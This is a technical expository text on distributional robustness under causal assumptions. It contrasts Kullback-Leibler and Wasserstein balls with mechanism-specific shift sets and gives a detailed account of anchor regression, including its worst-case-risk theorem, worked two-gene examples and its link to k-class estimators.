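# Causally structured shift sets: anchor regression and mechanism-specific perturbations

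## Guarantees over a set of distributions, and what a causal model adds

A predictive model is trained on data from one process and then used on data from a somewhat different one. For example, a hospital may change its testing rules, or a model trained in one city may be used in another where patients are older. Statisticians call such a difference a distribution shift. One way to prepare for it is to specify, before deployment, a set of distributions that the data might come from, and to require acceptable performance on every one of them. A causally structured shift set is a set of this kind based on causal assumptions about which parts of the data-generating process may change, and within what limits, while the rest stays the same.

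The vocabulary is small. A predictor $f$ takes observed features $X$ and outputs a guess at a target $Y$. A loss function $\ell$ scores the guess, for instance by its squared error, and the *risk* of $f$ under a distribution $P$ is the expected loss. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the *shift set*, the set of distributions over which someone wants a guarantee. The *worst-case risk* of $f$ is the largest risk that any member of $\mathcal{P}$ produces, and the robust predictor is the one that makes this number as small as possible:

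$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

A *certificate* is a proved upper bound on the risk of a given predictor that holds for every distribution in a stated shift set $\mathcal{P}$. If the deployment distribution lies outside $\mathcal{P}$, the certificate gives no bound, so its usefulness depends heavily on how $\mathcal{P}$ is chosen. Making $\mathcal{P}$ contain every distribution does not solve this, because generalisation under shift is impossible without some assumption about the test distribution, as Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) point out in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*.

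### A ball around the training distribution

The field that studies this min-max problem goes by the name of distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey it and follow the custom of crediting Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Sets of that type, which fix a few moments and leave everything else open, always let in implausible distributions, because wildly different distributions can share the same moments. In the 2010s researchers therefore turned to balls. They take a reference distribution $\hat P$, typically the training sample itself, and admit every distribution within a given *radius* $r$ of it:

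$$\mathcal{P}=\{P : D(P,\hat P)\le r\}.$$

$D$ is some measure of discrepancy between distributions. With $r=0$ only the training distribution remains, and a larger $r$ buys protection against more.

The two most common choices of $D$ are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability. It is infinite if the new distribution gives weight to anything the old one ruled out, so a ball around a training sample contains only reweightings of the cases in that sample. Kuhn and colleagues explain the optimal-transport idea behind the Wasserstein distance with two piles of sand. Given the effort of carrying a unit of sand between any two places, the distance is the least total effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. This distance can be finite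 even when the new distribution includes cases the old one ruled out, so a Wasserstein ball can contain distributions that include patients unlike any in the data.

Both balls turn a vague worry into a well-posed optimisation problem, but their radius is hard to interpret. In an invented example, 10 percent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, and doctors order a blood test for 80 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy. The clinic then starts testing everybody. The new joint distribution of disease and test order has a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old one of about 2.09 (in natural-log units). A ball just large enough to include this unremarkable policy also includes a clinic with the old ordering habits where about 97 percent of patients are sick. Nobody expects that clinic, yet a predictor that minimises worst-case risk over the ball has to hedge against it.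 A colleague who reads "radius 2.09" in a report also cannot recover the policy change that motivated it. With the Wasserstein distance, the analyst must also decide how much weight to give the difference between a healthy patient and a sick one relative to, say, a ten-year difference in age.

Statistical theory provides methods for choosing the radius so that the ball contains, with high probability, the distribution from which the sample came. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that such radii may depend on unknown constants and can be overly conservative in finite samples. A more basic problem is that these methods deal with sampling error, and the sampling error at the old clinic doesn't indicate how far the next clinic's distribution is from the old one's.

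Recent papers often criticize which distributions the ball includes. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026), Kullback-Leibler-type balls miss shifts to new kinds of cases, while relaxed Wasserstein balls can include many distributions that are inconsistent with the reference. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) isolates the gap between the worst loss in the ball and the loss under the distribution the predictor will face. The gap is zero if the real shift is a worst case for the ball. Often it is not, and the user then gives up some performance to protect against distributions that do not occur.

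Even a crude assumption about which part of the distribution can shift helped in one experiment on wine quality. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) reports models that were trained to predict quality on 1,500 red wines and then tested on white wines. Methods that guarded against changes in the whole joint distribution appeared to struggle with the shift from red to white, while a method that let only the distribution of the features change did better. However, the dataset was small, and the method that did better was the paper's own.

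### One mechanism changes, the others stay

A *structural causal model* supplies such structure systematically. It consists of one equation for each variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Each equation, or the conditional distribution it implies, is called a *mechanism*.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use a medical example that needs only four variables: age, disease, the decision to order a laboratory test, and the test result. Age influences the risk of disease, both influence whether the doctor orders the test, and a result exists only if the doctor did. The joint distribution then splits into

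$$P(\text{age})\;P(\text{disease}\mid\text{age})\;P(\text{order}\mid\text{age, disease})\;P(\text{result}\mid\text{age, disease, order}).$$

A new testing policy replaces the third factor. It doesn't change patients' ages, whether they are sick, or the chemistry of the test, so the other three factors stay the same. A shift set built on this model contains the distributions produced by limited changes to the third factor. It excludes the clinic with 97 percent sick patients, no matter how large a change the limit allows.

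The distribution of a predictor's data can still change a lot. In the invented clinic, 47 percent of patients with a test order had the disease under the old policy, because doctors mostly tested people who looked ill. Once everybody gets the test, the figure is 10 percent. A model that had learned to treat the order as a warning sign now makes errors, although the disease behaves as before. The common assumption that only the distribution of the features shifts, while the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays constant, excludes this case.

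Any joint distribution can be factorised in many ways, and changing one factor while holding the others fixed requires no causal knowledge. But Thams and colleagues show that an arbitrary factorisation can produce unrealistic shifts. Suppose we write the same distribution as $P(\text{disease})\,P(\text{order}\mid\text{disease})\,P(\text{result, age}\mid\text{order, disease})$ and change only the middle factor. Age is now conditioned on the test order, so changing the ordering rate also changes the age distribution of the population, which no testing policy does.

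Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, saw a similar effect on a real diagnostic model. They searched for the 60 percent of cases on which the model did worst. The age distribution of the selected patients moved substantially away from the observed one when the search could shift the features freely, but stayed the same when it could change only how clinicians order tests. They note that the causal reading requires the variables held fixed to include enough of what drives both the ordering decision and its consequences. If doctors order tests based on something the records omit, the computed shift need not match any test-ordering policy.

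### Shifts, hidden causes and instruments

An *intervention* is an outside change that replaces one or more equations of the model. A *shift intervention* is a mild kind that adds an amount $v$ to an equation, and the change propagates through everything downstream. Some causes are usually missing from the data, and an unobserved variable $H$ that affects both $X$ and $Y$ is called a *hidden confounder*. An *exogenous* variable $A$ is one that nothing else in the model causes, such as the batch in which a laboratory processed its samples. If $A$ is also unrelated to $H$ and affects $Y$ only through $X$, it is an *instrumental variable*, or instrument.

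A small system from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, contains all of these:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X,\qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

$A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $H$ and the two noise terms are independent standard normal variables. For example, $X$ and $Y$ could be the activity of two genes, $H$ the activity of an unmeasured third gene that regulates both, and $A$ the experimental batch. The causal coefficient of $X$ is 1, so raising $X$ by one unit by intervention raises $Y$ by one. Ordinary least squares gives 5/3 because a high $X$ tends to come with a high $H$, which also raises $Y$ directly. Using $A$ as an instrument recovers the causal value. A one-unit increase in $A$ raises $X$ by one, which in turn raises $Y$ by one. $A$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, so the ratio of the two effects, 1, is the causal coefficient.

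According to *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020), a causal model can support a guarantee on prediction even if it is wrong about the order of causes or about counterfactuals. It only has to reproduce the training distribution and generate the right test distributions through its interventions. Christiansen and colleagues also stress that these test distributions can lie far from the training distribution in any commonly used metric. The causal model may therefore provide a guarantee where a ball of sensible radius around the training distribution would not.

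### The causal coefficients as the answer to unlimited interventions

The link between causes and worst cases is older than this literature. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with observing in 1943 that the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. This requires that the outside change not act directly on $Y$ and that it leave the mechanism from $X$ to $Y$ intact.

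In a linear model a minimax result follows in a few lines, and it survives hidden confounding. Let $\beta$ be the vector of causal coefficients and let $\xi$ collect the noise and the hidden causes in the equation for $Y$, so that $Y = X^\top\beta + \xi$. A predictor with coefficients $b$ makes the error

$$Y - X^\top b = X^\top(\beta - b) + \xi.$$

Suppose an adversary can shift $X$ by an arbitrary vector $v$, which changes the error by $v^\top(\beta-b)$. This term is zero if $b=\beta$. Otherwise, the adversary can choose $v$ to make the squared error arbitrarily large. Only the causal coefficients keep the worst-case risk finite when interventions on the predictors are unbounded, so they are *minimax-optimal*. Christiansen and colleagues extend this result to nonlinear models, where the causal function is a minimax solution if at least one admissible intervention makes $X$ independent of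 $H$.

As a recipe for prediction, though, this is very cautious. The expected squared errors in the two-gene system, worked out from its equations for a fixed shift in $X$, show the price:

| Coefficient on $X$ | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.38 | 3.76 | 4.24 | 18.33 |
| 5/3 (least squares) | 3.22 | 4.66 | 47.67 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift. At zero shift, that error is more than 1.5 times that of least squares, because the causal coefficient does not use what $X$ reveals about $H$. Its error is lower than that of least squares only beyond a shift of 2. For someone who knows that shifts will not exceed 1.8, the best choice is a coefficient of 1.38, which lies between the two. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that exact invariance is too conservative because real perturbations are rarely arbitrarily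 large. The medical example shows a more extreme form of this caution. A predictor that ignores the test and diagnoses by age alone has the same risk under every testing policy. It loses all the information in the test, but it is safe even if doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick, which is the worst case for a model that treats a test order as a sign of disease.

Limiting the set of shifts has a drawback, shown in the last column of the table. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor optimised for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal function when the actual interventions fall outside that set. The causal function is not robust to every kind of shift either. Rothenhäusler and colleagues constructed a system where the shift acts on the hidden confounder instead of $X$, and there the causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every size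 of shift.

### Two families of shift sets, and the question they raise

Two families of methods offer a middle ground. Anchor regression, proposed by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, covers shifts of bounded strength along the directions in which exogenous variables already moved the training data. Its central theorem shows that minimising the worst-case risk over those shifts is equivalent to ordinary least squares with an added penalty. The other family starts from the factorised distribution. The analyst chooses which mechanisms may change, such as the ordering of tests, and limits how much they can change. The rest are held fixed.

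Both families still require someone to choose how strong a shift the guarantee should cover, and this choice is what made the ball's radius so hard to interpret. But they express the strength as a multiple of the variation between past batches, or as a change in testing rates, which a laboratory head or a clinician can debate. In exchange, the analyst has to make assumptions that a ball doesn't require, about which variables are exogenous, where outside changes enter and which mechanisms stay fixed. Data can contradict some of these assumptions, but, as Bühlmann notes of invariance, they can be tested only in environments already observed, and the guarantee concerns new ones. The case for causal shift sets depends on whether anyone can check these assumptions better than they can check a radius.

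## Anchor regression: a penalty that equals a worst-case risk

A laboratory that has processed its samples in several batches has some evidence about shifts, because it can see how much the batches differ and in which variables. Anchor regression uses this variation to build its shift set. The training data determine the directions and relative sizes of the covered shifts, and the analyst chooses one number, the strength γ, which scales the whole set. Rothenhäusler and colleagues contrast this with methods where the analyst specifies the set in advance.

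### The model

The model contains a vector of predictors $X$, a target $Y$, hidden variables $H$ and observed exogenous variables $A$, the *anchors*. A batch label can serve as an anchor, and so can a date or a measured quantity such as the temperature of the room. All equations are linear, and stacked on top of each other they read

$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+MA.$$

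The matrix $B$ holds the effects of $X$, $Y$ and $H$ on one another, and $\varepsilon$ is a vector of noise terms, one for each equation. The *shift matrix* $M$ describes how strongly each anchor enters each equation. The anchors are independent of the noise, and $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero, which the analyst can arrange by centring the data. The analyst does not know $B$ or $M$ and does not observe $H$.

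The effects in $B$ may be cyclic, as when two genes regulate each other, and the equations then describe the equilibrium. The model requires only that $I-B$ be invertible, so that the system has exactly one solution, $(I-B)^{-1}(\varepsilon+MA)$. With a single variable of each kind, Rothenhäusler and colleagues count 512 causal graphs that the model permits, and the analyst does not have to choose among them.

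In a new environment, a shift $v$ takes the place of the anchor term $MA$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+v.$$

The shift can affect the equations for $X$, $Y$ and $H$, and it can be fixed or random, as long as it is independent of the noise. The matrix $B$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ must stay the same as in training. This is a substantial restriction. If one gene regulates another more weakly in the new environment, then $B$ has changed and the guarantee below doesn't apply.

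### The estimator and its guarantee

Take a linear predictor with coefficients $b$. Its error, or residual, is $Y-X^\top b$. Anchor regression splits this residual into the part that the anchors can predict and the rest. Write $P_A$ for the linear projection onto the anchors. If the anchor is a batch label, $P_A$ replaces each value by the mean of its batch. The anchor regression coefficients are

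$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^\top b))^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves a variable unchanged and the expectations refer to the training distribution. With $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ puts an extra price on errors that differ systematically between batches. The formula needs $A$ only during training, and the finished predictor uses $X$ alone.

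Statisticians often add penalties to a regression, usually on the size of the coefficients, to keep it from fitting noise in a small sample. The anchor regression penalty addresses a different problem, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe as overfitting to the training distribution. This problem would remain even with unlimited data.

Their Theorem 1 gives the penalty an exact meaning. For every coefficient vector $b$,

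$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^\top b))^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^\top b))^2\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the expectation under the shift $v$, and the covered shifts are

$$C^\gamma=\{v:\ vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one is positive semidefinite. This amounts to requiring, for every vector $u$,

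$$(u^\top v)^2\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top MA)^2\big].$$

In every direction, the squared shift may be at most $\gamma$ times the average squared shift that the anchors produced in that direction during training. With $\gamma=4$, a new batch may shift up to twice as far as a typical training batch. If the anchors never moved the system in some direction, no shift is allowed in that direction, however large $\gamma$ is.

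The right-hand side of the theorem depends on $B$, $M$ and the hidden variables, which are all unknown, but the analyst can estimate the left-hand side from $X$, $Y$ and $A$. Because the two sides are equal, the quantity that the regression minimises is a tight certificate. The theorem holds for any $b$, so an analyst can also compute a certificate for an existing linear predictor without refitting it. The equality extends to random shifts if $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ obeys the bound in place of $vv^\top$.

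### Why the two sides are equal

The proof starts by solving the system for the residual. Under a shift $v$, the variables equal $(I-B)^{-1}(\varepsilon+v)$, and the residual is a linear combination of them. It follows that

$$Y-X^\top b=w^\top(\varepsilon+v),$$

where the vector $w$ depends on $b$ and $B$ only. Each entry of $w$ gives the amount by which the residual changes when the corresponding equation receives an extra unit.

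Next, square this and take the expectation. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the cross term vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2\big]+(w^\top v)^2.$$

The first term is the same for every shift. An adversary who wants to raise the risk can only work on the second.

To find the maximum of the second term, let $\Sigma=M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top$. Applying the definition of $C^\gamma$ in the direction $w$ gives $(w^\top v)^2\le\gamma\,w^\top\Sigma w$. If $w^\top\Sigma w$ is positive, the shift $v=\sqrt{\gamma}\,\Sigma w/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ attains this bound, and it belongs to $C^\gamma$ by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If $w^\top\Sigma w$ is zero, no shift in $C^\gamma$ affects the residual.

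We now find these two terms in the training data, where the residual is $w^\top\varepsilon+w^\top MA$. The anchors carry no information about the noise, so they predict exactly $w^\top MA$ and leave $w^\top\varepsilon$. The mean square of $w^\top\varepsilon$ is the first term of the anchor regression objective. The mean square of $w^\top MA$ is $w^\top\Sigma w$, and γ times this is the second term. This completes the proof.

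The argument uses only means and covariances, so the noise and the anchors can have any distribution with finite variance. But it relies on linearity, which makes a shift's effect on the residual proportional to the shift. Doubling $v$ quadruples its contribution to the mean squared error, so the largest covered shift contributes a fixed multiple of what the anchors contributed in training.

### The two genes again

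The two-gene system has $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, with a batch label $A=\pm1$ and unit variance for everything else. The residual of a predictor with coefficient $b$ is

$$Y-bX=(1-b)A+(3-b)H+(1-b)\varepsilon_X+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Only the first term depends on the batch. The anchor regression objective is therefore

$$(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1+\gamma(1-b)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

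$$b^\gamma=\frac{4+\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

This equals 5/3 at $\gamma=1$, the least-squares value, and falls to 9/7, or about 1.29, at $\gamma=5$. As $\gamma \to \infty$, it approaches 1, the causal coefficient. The coefficient of 1.38 that was best for shifts of up to 1.8 is the solution for $\gamma=1.8^2=3.24$.

The batch enters only the equation for $X$, so $C^\gamma$ consists of shifts of $X$ by an amount $t$ with $t^2\le\gamma$. For a new batch with $t^2=5$, the largest value allowed when $\gamma=5$, least squares has a risk of 5.44, the causal coefficient has a risk of 5.00, and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has a risk of 4.43, which equals its certificate.

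The shift contributes 2.22 to the risk of least squares, but only 0.41 to that of anchor regression. The causal coefficient removes this contribution, but its risk from the hidden gene and the noise is 5.00, compared with 4.02 for anchor regression.

Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has lower risk than both least squares and the causal coefficient only for shifts between about 1.48 and 3.46. Below that range least squares has the lowest risk, and above it the causal coefficient does. The shift set ends at about 2.24, and the theorem does not guarantee that anchor regression has lower risk than the causal coefficient beyond that point.

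### A shift that the batches never showed

Suppose instead that $X$ keeps its equation and the hidden gene shifts, so that $H$ has mean 1.8. The training batches never shifted $H$, and this shift lies outside $C^\gamma$ for every γ. The table compares the risks under this shift, computed from the system's equations, with those under the covered shift.

| Predictor | Coefficient | $X$ shifted, $t^2=5$ | $H$ shifted by 1.8 |
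|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, γ = 0 | 2 | 8.00 | 6.24 |
| Least squares, γ = 1 | 5/3 | 5.44 | 8.98 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 9/7 | 4.43 | 13.54 |
| Causal coefficient, γ → ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 17.96 |

Every increase in γ now raises the risk. Least squares, which previously had a higher risk than both of the more cautious predictors, now has a lower risk than either, and the causal coefficient has the highest. This happens because a shift of $X$ enters the residual with the factor $1-b$, and a shift of $H$ enters it with the factor $3-b$. Moving $b$ from 5/3 towards 1 brings the first factor closer to zero but enlarges the second, so the predictor becomes less sensitive to shifts of $X$ and more sensitive to shifts of $H$.

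A modest change in $H$ can void the certificate. If $X$ receives no shift of its own, the risk of the $\gamma=5$ predictor exceeds 4.43 once the hidden gene shifts by more than about 0.37 of its standard deviation. The laboratory cannot directly detect the shift, because it does not measure $H$, and a second causal model may fit the same training data.

### Anchors need not be instruments

The failure has a remedy if the training data contain an anchor that does move $H$. Change the system so that the batch acts on the hidden gene: $H=A+\varepsilon_H$, $X=H+\varepsilon_X$, and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$ as before. The batch part of the residual is now $(3-b)A$, and the same estimator gives

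$$b^\gamma=\frac{4+3\gamma}{2+\gamma}.$$

The coefficient rises from 7/3 at $\gamma=1$ to 19/7, about 2.71, at $\gamma=5$, and approaches 3 as $\gamma$ grows, moving away from the causal value of 1. This is the right direction for predicting under shifts of $H$. If $H$ shifts by $\sqrt5$, the predictor with $\gamma=5$ has a risk of 4.43, while the causal coefficient has a risk of 25. The method does not require information about which gene the batches affect.

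The batch label is not a valid instrument here, because the batch acts on the hidden confounder $H$. Dividing the effect of the batch on $Y$ by its effect on $X$ gives 3, which is three times the true causal effect of $X$ on $Y$. As a prediction rule, though, the coefficient 3 has a risk of 5.00 however far $H$ shifts, as the theorem guarantees. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow anchors that would be invalid as instruments, and in return they explicitly give up the claim to identify causal coefficients.

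Anchors may also act on the target, a case that the classical result on causal coefficients excludes. Suppose the batch label $A$ enters only the target's equation, with $Y=X+2H+A+\varepsilon_Y$ and $X=H+\varepsilon_X$. The residual $Y-bX$ then contains $A$ with coefficient 1 for every $b$, so the best $b$ is 2 at every $\gamma$, and the worst-case risk is $3+\gamma$. This certificate is correct, but it is mostly useful for showing that no linear function of $X$ can reduce the risk from shifts in $A$.

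The situation is better if $Y$ also influences some of the predictors, because $X$ then contains information about the shift in $Y$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the risk of the limiting coefficient stays constant however strongly $Y$ is shifted.

### From adjustment to instrumental variables

The strength γ connects three methods that statisticians and economists already used. With $\gamma=0$, errors that follow the anchors are not penalized, and the method is the same as *partialling out* the anchors, which means subtracting the batch means from $X$ and $Y$ and then regressing what is left. Epidemiologists do this when they adjust for a study site. Partialling out gives a coefficient of 2 in the first two-gene system, and it is the best choice if the new environment has no shift ($v=0$).

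Ordinary least squares is anchor regression with $\gamma=1$, so by Theorem 1 it minimises the worst-case risk over shifts no larger than those in the training data. An analyst who pools several batches and runs an ordinary regression has therefore chosen a shift set, perhaps unintentionally.

As γ goes to infinity, anchor regression approaches *two-stage least squares*, the standard estimator for instrumental variables. This estimator first predicts $X$ from $A$ and then regresses $Y$ on those predictions. If several coefficient vectors remove the anchor part of the residual completely, the limit is the one with the smallest training error.

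Sometimes no vector removes it, as in the example where the batch acted only on $Y$. The worst-case risk then grows without bound as γ grows. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *projectability*. It holds when adding the column of covariances between $A$ and $Y$ to the matrix of covariances between $A$ and $X$ does not change the matrix's rank. It involves only observed variables, so an analyst can test it.

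If projectability holds and the solution at $\gamma=0$ equals the limit as $\gamma\to\infty$, then every $\gamma$ gives the same coefficients, and their risk is the same under any shift in the directions that the anchors span. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call such coefficients *anchor stable*. The two-gene system does not meet this condition, because its coefficient is 2 at one end of the range of $\gamma$ and 1 at the other.

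For finite samples the formula turned out to be older than its interpretation. Rothenhäusler and colleagues credit Martin Emil Jakobsen with noticing that it coincides with the *k-class estimators*, a family that the econometrician Henri Theil introduced in the 1950s to estimate causal effects. Its members differ in a number κ, with least squares at $\kappa=0$ and two-stage least squares at $\kappa=1$. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) works out the translation, which in terms of γ is

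$$\kappa=1-\frac1\gamma,\qquad \gamma=\frac1{1-\kappa}.$$

A strength of $\gamma=5$ thus corresponds to $\kappa=0.8$. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) extends the robustness result to general k-class estimators with a fixed $\kappa\in[0,1)$. In its shift set, the anchors' second moments can grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\kappa)$. Some well-known k-class estimators, such as the Fuller estimator, compute $\kappa$ from the data, so a guarantee for a fixed $\kappa$ does not automatically apply to them.

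Econometricians judge a k-class estimator by how well it recovers a causal effect, which requires valid and sufficiently strong instruments. The link to anchor regression also gives the estimator a predictive guarantee. According to *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, this guarantee holds for fixed κ below 1 even if the data cannot identify the causal effect or the analyst wrongly assumed that the anchors have no direct effect on $Y$.

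*Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (2024) applies the same interpretation to weak instruments, which explain little of the variation in $X$. Two-stage least squares uses only that explained part, so its estimates become erratic. A k-class estimator with κ below 1 also uses the remaining variation, and econometricians had observed that particular choices of κ improve the estimates. Under the robust interpretation, such an estimator guards against bounded shifts, whereas two-stage least squares guards against unbounded ones.

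### Computing it on data

Anchor regression requires no special optimisation software. Collect the observations in matrices $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf A$ and a vector $\mathbf Y$, and let $\Pi_{\mathbf A}$ be the matrix that projects onto the columns of $\mathbf A$. Then form the matrix

$$W=I+(\sqrt\gamma-1)\,\Pi_{\mathbf A}$$

and run ordinary least squares of $W\mathbf Y$ on $W\mathbf X$. With a batch label as the anchor, multiplying the data by $W$ keeps each sample's deviation from its batch mean and stretches the batch means by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. For $\gamma=4$ the centres of the batches end up twice as far from the overall mean. Rothenhäusler and colleagues interpret the result as artificial data from a more strongly perturbed experiment. They warn that the p-values and confidence intervals that a regression program prints for the transformed data are not valid, because hidden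 confounding can upset the usual calculation.

Gene-expression studies often have more predictors than samples. For these the same transformation works with the *lasso*, a regression that adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound how far the worst-case risk of the fitted predictor exceeds the smallest achievable one. With $d$ predictors, $k$ anchor levels and $s$ nonzero coefficients in the ideal solution, the excess is of order

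$$\frac{s\,(\log d+\log k)}{n_{\min}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of samples in the smallest batch. The bound assumes Gaussian noise, a condition on how strongly the predictors are correlated, and equal weight for every batch. The size of the smallest batch matters because the penalty depends on batch means, and a mean over a dozen samples is imprecise however large the other batches are. The equality in Theorem 1 holds for the true training distribution. An analyst with a finite sample has an estimate of the certificate.

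### The same shift in a Kullback-Leibler ball

To see how a ball around the training distribution would handle the shift in the two-gene example, let $A$ be standard normal instead of $\pm1$, so that all variables are Gaussian and the comparison is cleanest. The anchor regression coefficients stay the same because they depend only on variances and covariances. Suppose the batches become more diverse in deployment, and the variance of $A$ rises from 1 to 5. The random-shift version of the set for $\gamma=5$ contains this change, and the certificate of the $\gamma=5$ predictor is again 4.43.

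The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and the old distribution of $A$ is

$$\tfrac12(5-1-\ln5)\approx1.195$$

nats, or natural-log units. Since nothing else in the system changes, this is also the divergence for the system as a whole, and a ball with this radius is just large enough to contain the shift.

Let $R$ be the residual and $\sigma_b^2$ its training variance. The worst-case distribution in such a ball is the training density multiplied by $\exp(\eta R^2)$ for some $\eta>0$ and rescaled to integrate to 1, so cases with large errors get more weight. This *exponential tilt* of a Gaussian is also a Gaussian, with a larger variance. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (2026) derives a worst case of the same form for controllers of linear systems with Gaussian disturbances.

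If the tilt multiplies the variance of $R$ by a factor $s$, it uses up a divergence of $\tfrac12(s-1-\ln s)$. So let $s$ be the factor at which this expression equals the radius $r$. To see that no other distribution in the ball does more damage, one can use a standard inequality that holds for every distribution $Q$ and training distribution $P$:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R^2]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\eta R^2}\big].$$

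Setting $\eta=(1-1/s)/(2\sigma_b^2)$ makes the last term $\tfrac12\ln s$. The divergence is at most $r$, so the right-hand side is at most $\tfrac12(s-1)$. Dividing by $\eta$ gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[R^2]\le s\,\sigma_b^2$, and the tilted distribution attains this bound.

At a radius of 1.195, the factor $s$ is 5. The $\gamma=5$ predictor has a training risk of 4.10, so its exact worst-case risk over the ball is $5 \times 4.10 = 20.5$. Its exact worst-case risk over the anchor set is 4.43.

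The ball also leads to a different choice of predictor. The factor $s$ depends only on the radius, so minimising $s\,\sigma_b^2$ over $b$ is the same as minimising $\sigma_b^2$, and the solution is ordinary least squares at every radius. An analyst who enlarges the ball to be more careful gets a larger bound but the same coefficients. At this radius the bound is lower for least squares (18.3) than for the causal coefficient (25.0), even though least squares has the highest risk of the three predictors under the shift that motivated the ball.

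This happens because Gaussian residuals from different predictors differ only in scale. The ball treats residual variance the same whether it comes from the batches, the hidden gene or noise. The batches account for about 2 percent of the variance of the $\gamma=5$ predictor's training residual. The anchor set multiplies just that share by five, while the ball allows an adversary to multiply the entire variance by five. The worst distribution in the ball raises the variance of the hidden gene from 1 to 3.87, but that of the batch variable $A$ only from 1 to 1.08.

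Part of the gap arises because the ball is centered on the distribution of the whole system. Most analysts would center it on the distribution of the observed $X$ and $Y$, where the same shift has a divergence of only 0.391. The bound for the $\gamma=5$ predictor then drops to 11.6, which is still more than two and a half times the anchor certificate, and least squares remains the solution.

The larger bound also covers shifts that the anchor set excludes. The ball of radius 1.195 around the whole system contains shifts of up to about 1.55 in the mean of $H$. If that mean shifts by 1.5 while the batches vary as they did in training, the risk of the $\gamma=5$ predictor is 10.7, which is more than twice its anchor certificate but below the ball's bound of 20.5.

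## How large the shift set is and what shape it has

Anchor regression still has a radius. The strength γ limits how large a squared shift may be, in units of the average squared shift during training, and this unit depends on which batches the laboratory processed. Suppose the batches of one laboratory shift a gene by 1 in either direction, and those of a more careful laboratory by 0.5. To cover a future shift of 2, the first laboratory needs γ = 4 and the second γ = 16. If the first laboratory doubles its data with samples from batches that have no shift, its average squared shift halves. A set with γ = 5 then covers squared shifts up to 2.5 instead of 5, although the risk of a bad batch next year has not changed. A γ copied from another study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the shifts were in that study's batches.

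### Choosing γ

For a fixed predictor, the certificate is linear in γ. By Theorem 1, the worst-case risk at strength γ is $a+\gamma c$, where $a$ is the mean square of the part of the residual that the anchors cannot predict and $c$ is the mean square of the part that they can. An analyst who knows how far future batches may shift can set γ accordingly. Most analysts don't know this, and there are two common substitutes.

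One way to interpret γ is through the quantiles of the risk across environments, where the risk in a single environment is the expected squared error given $A$. If $X$, $Y$ and $A$ are jointly Gaussian, this risk equals $a$ plus $c$ times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The 95% quantile of that variable is 3.84, so 95% of environments have a risk below $a+3.84\,c$, and anchor regression with γ = 3.84 minimises this threshold. Least squares (γ = 1) minimises the 68% quantile, and γ = 5 corresponds to about the 97.5% quantile. This interpretation needs no causal model, but it applies only to environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones, so it gives no probability for a batch from a new machine.

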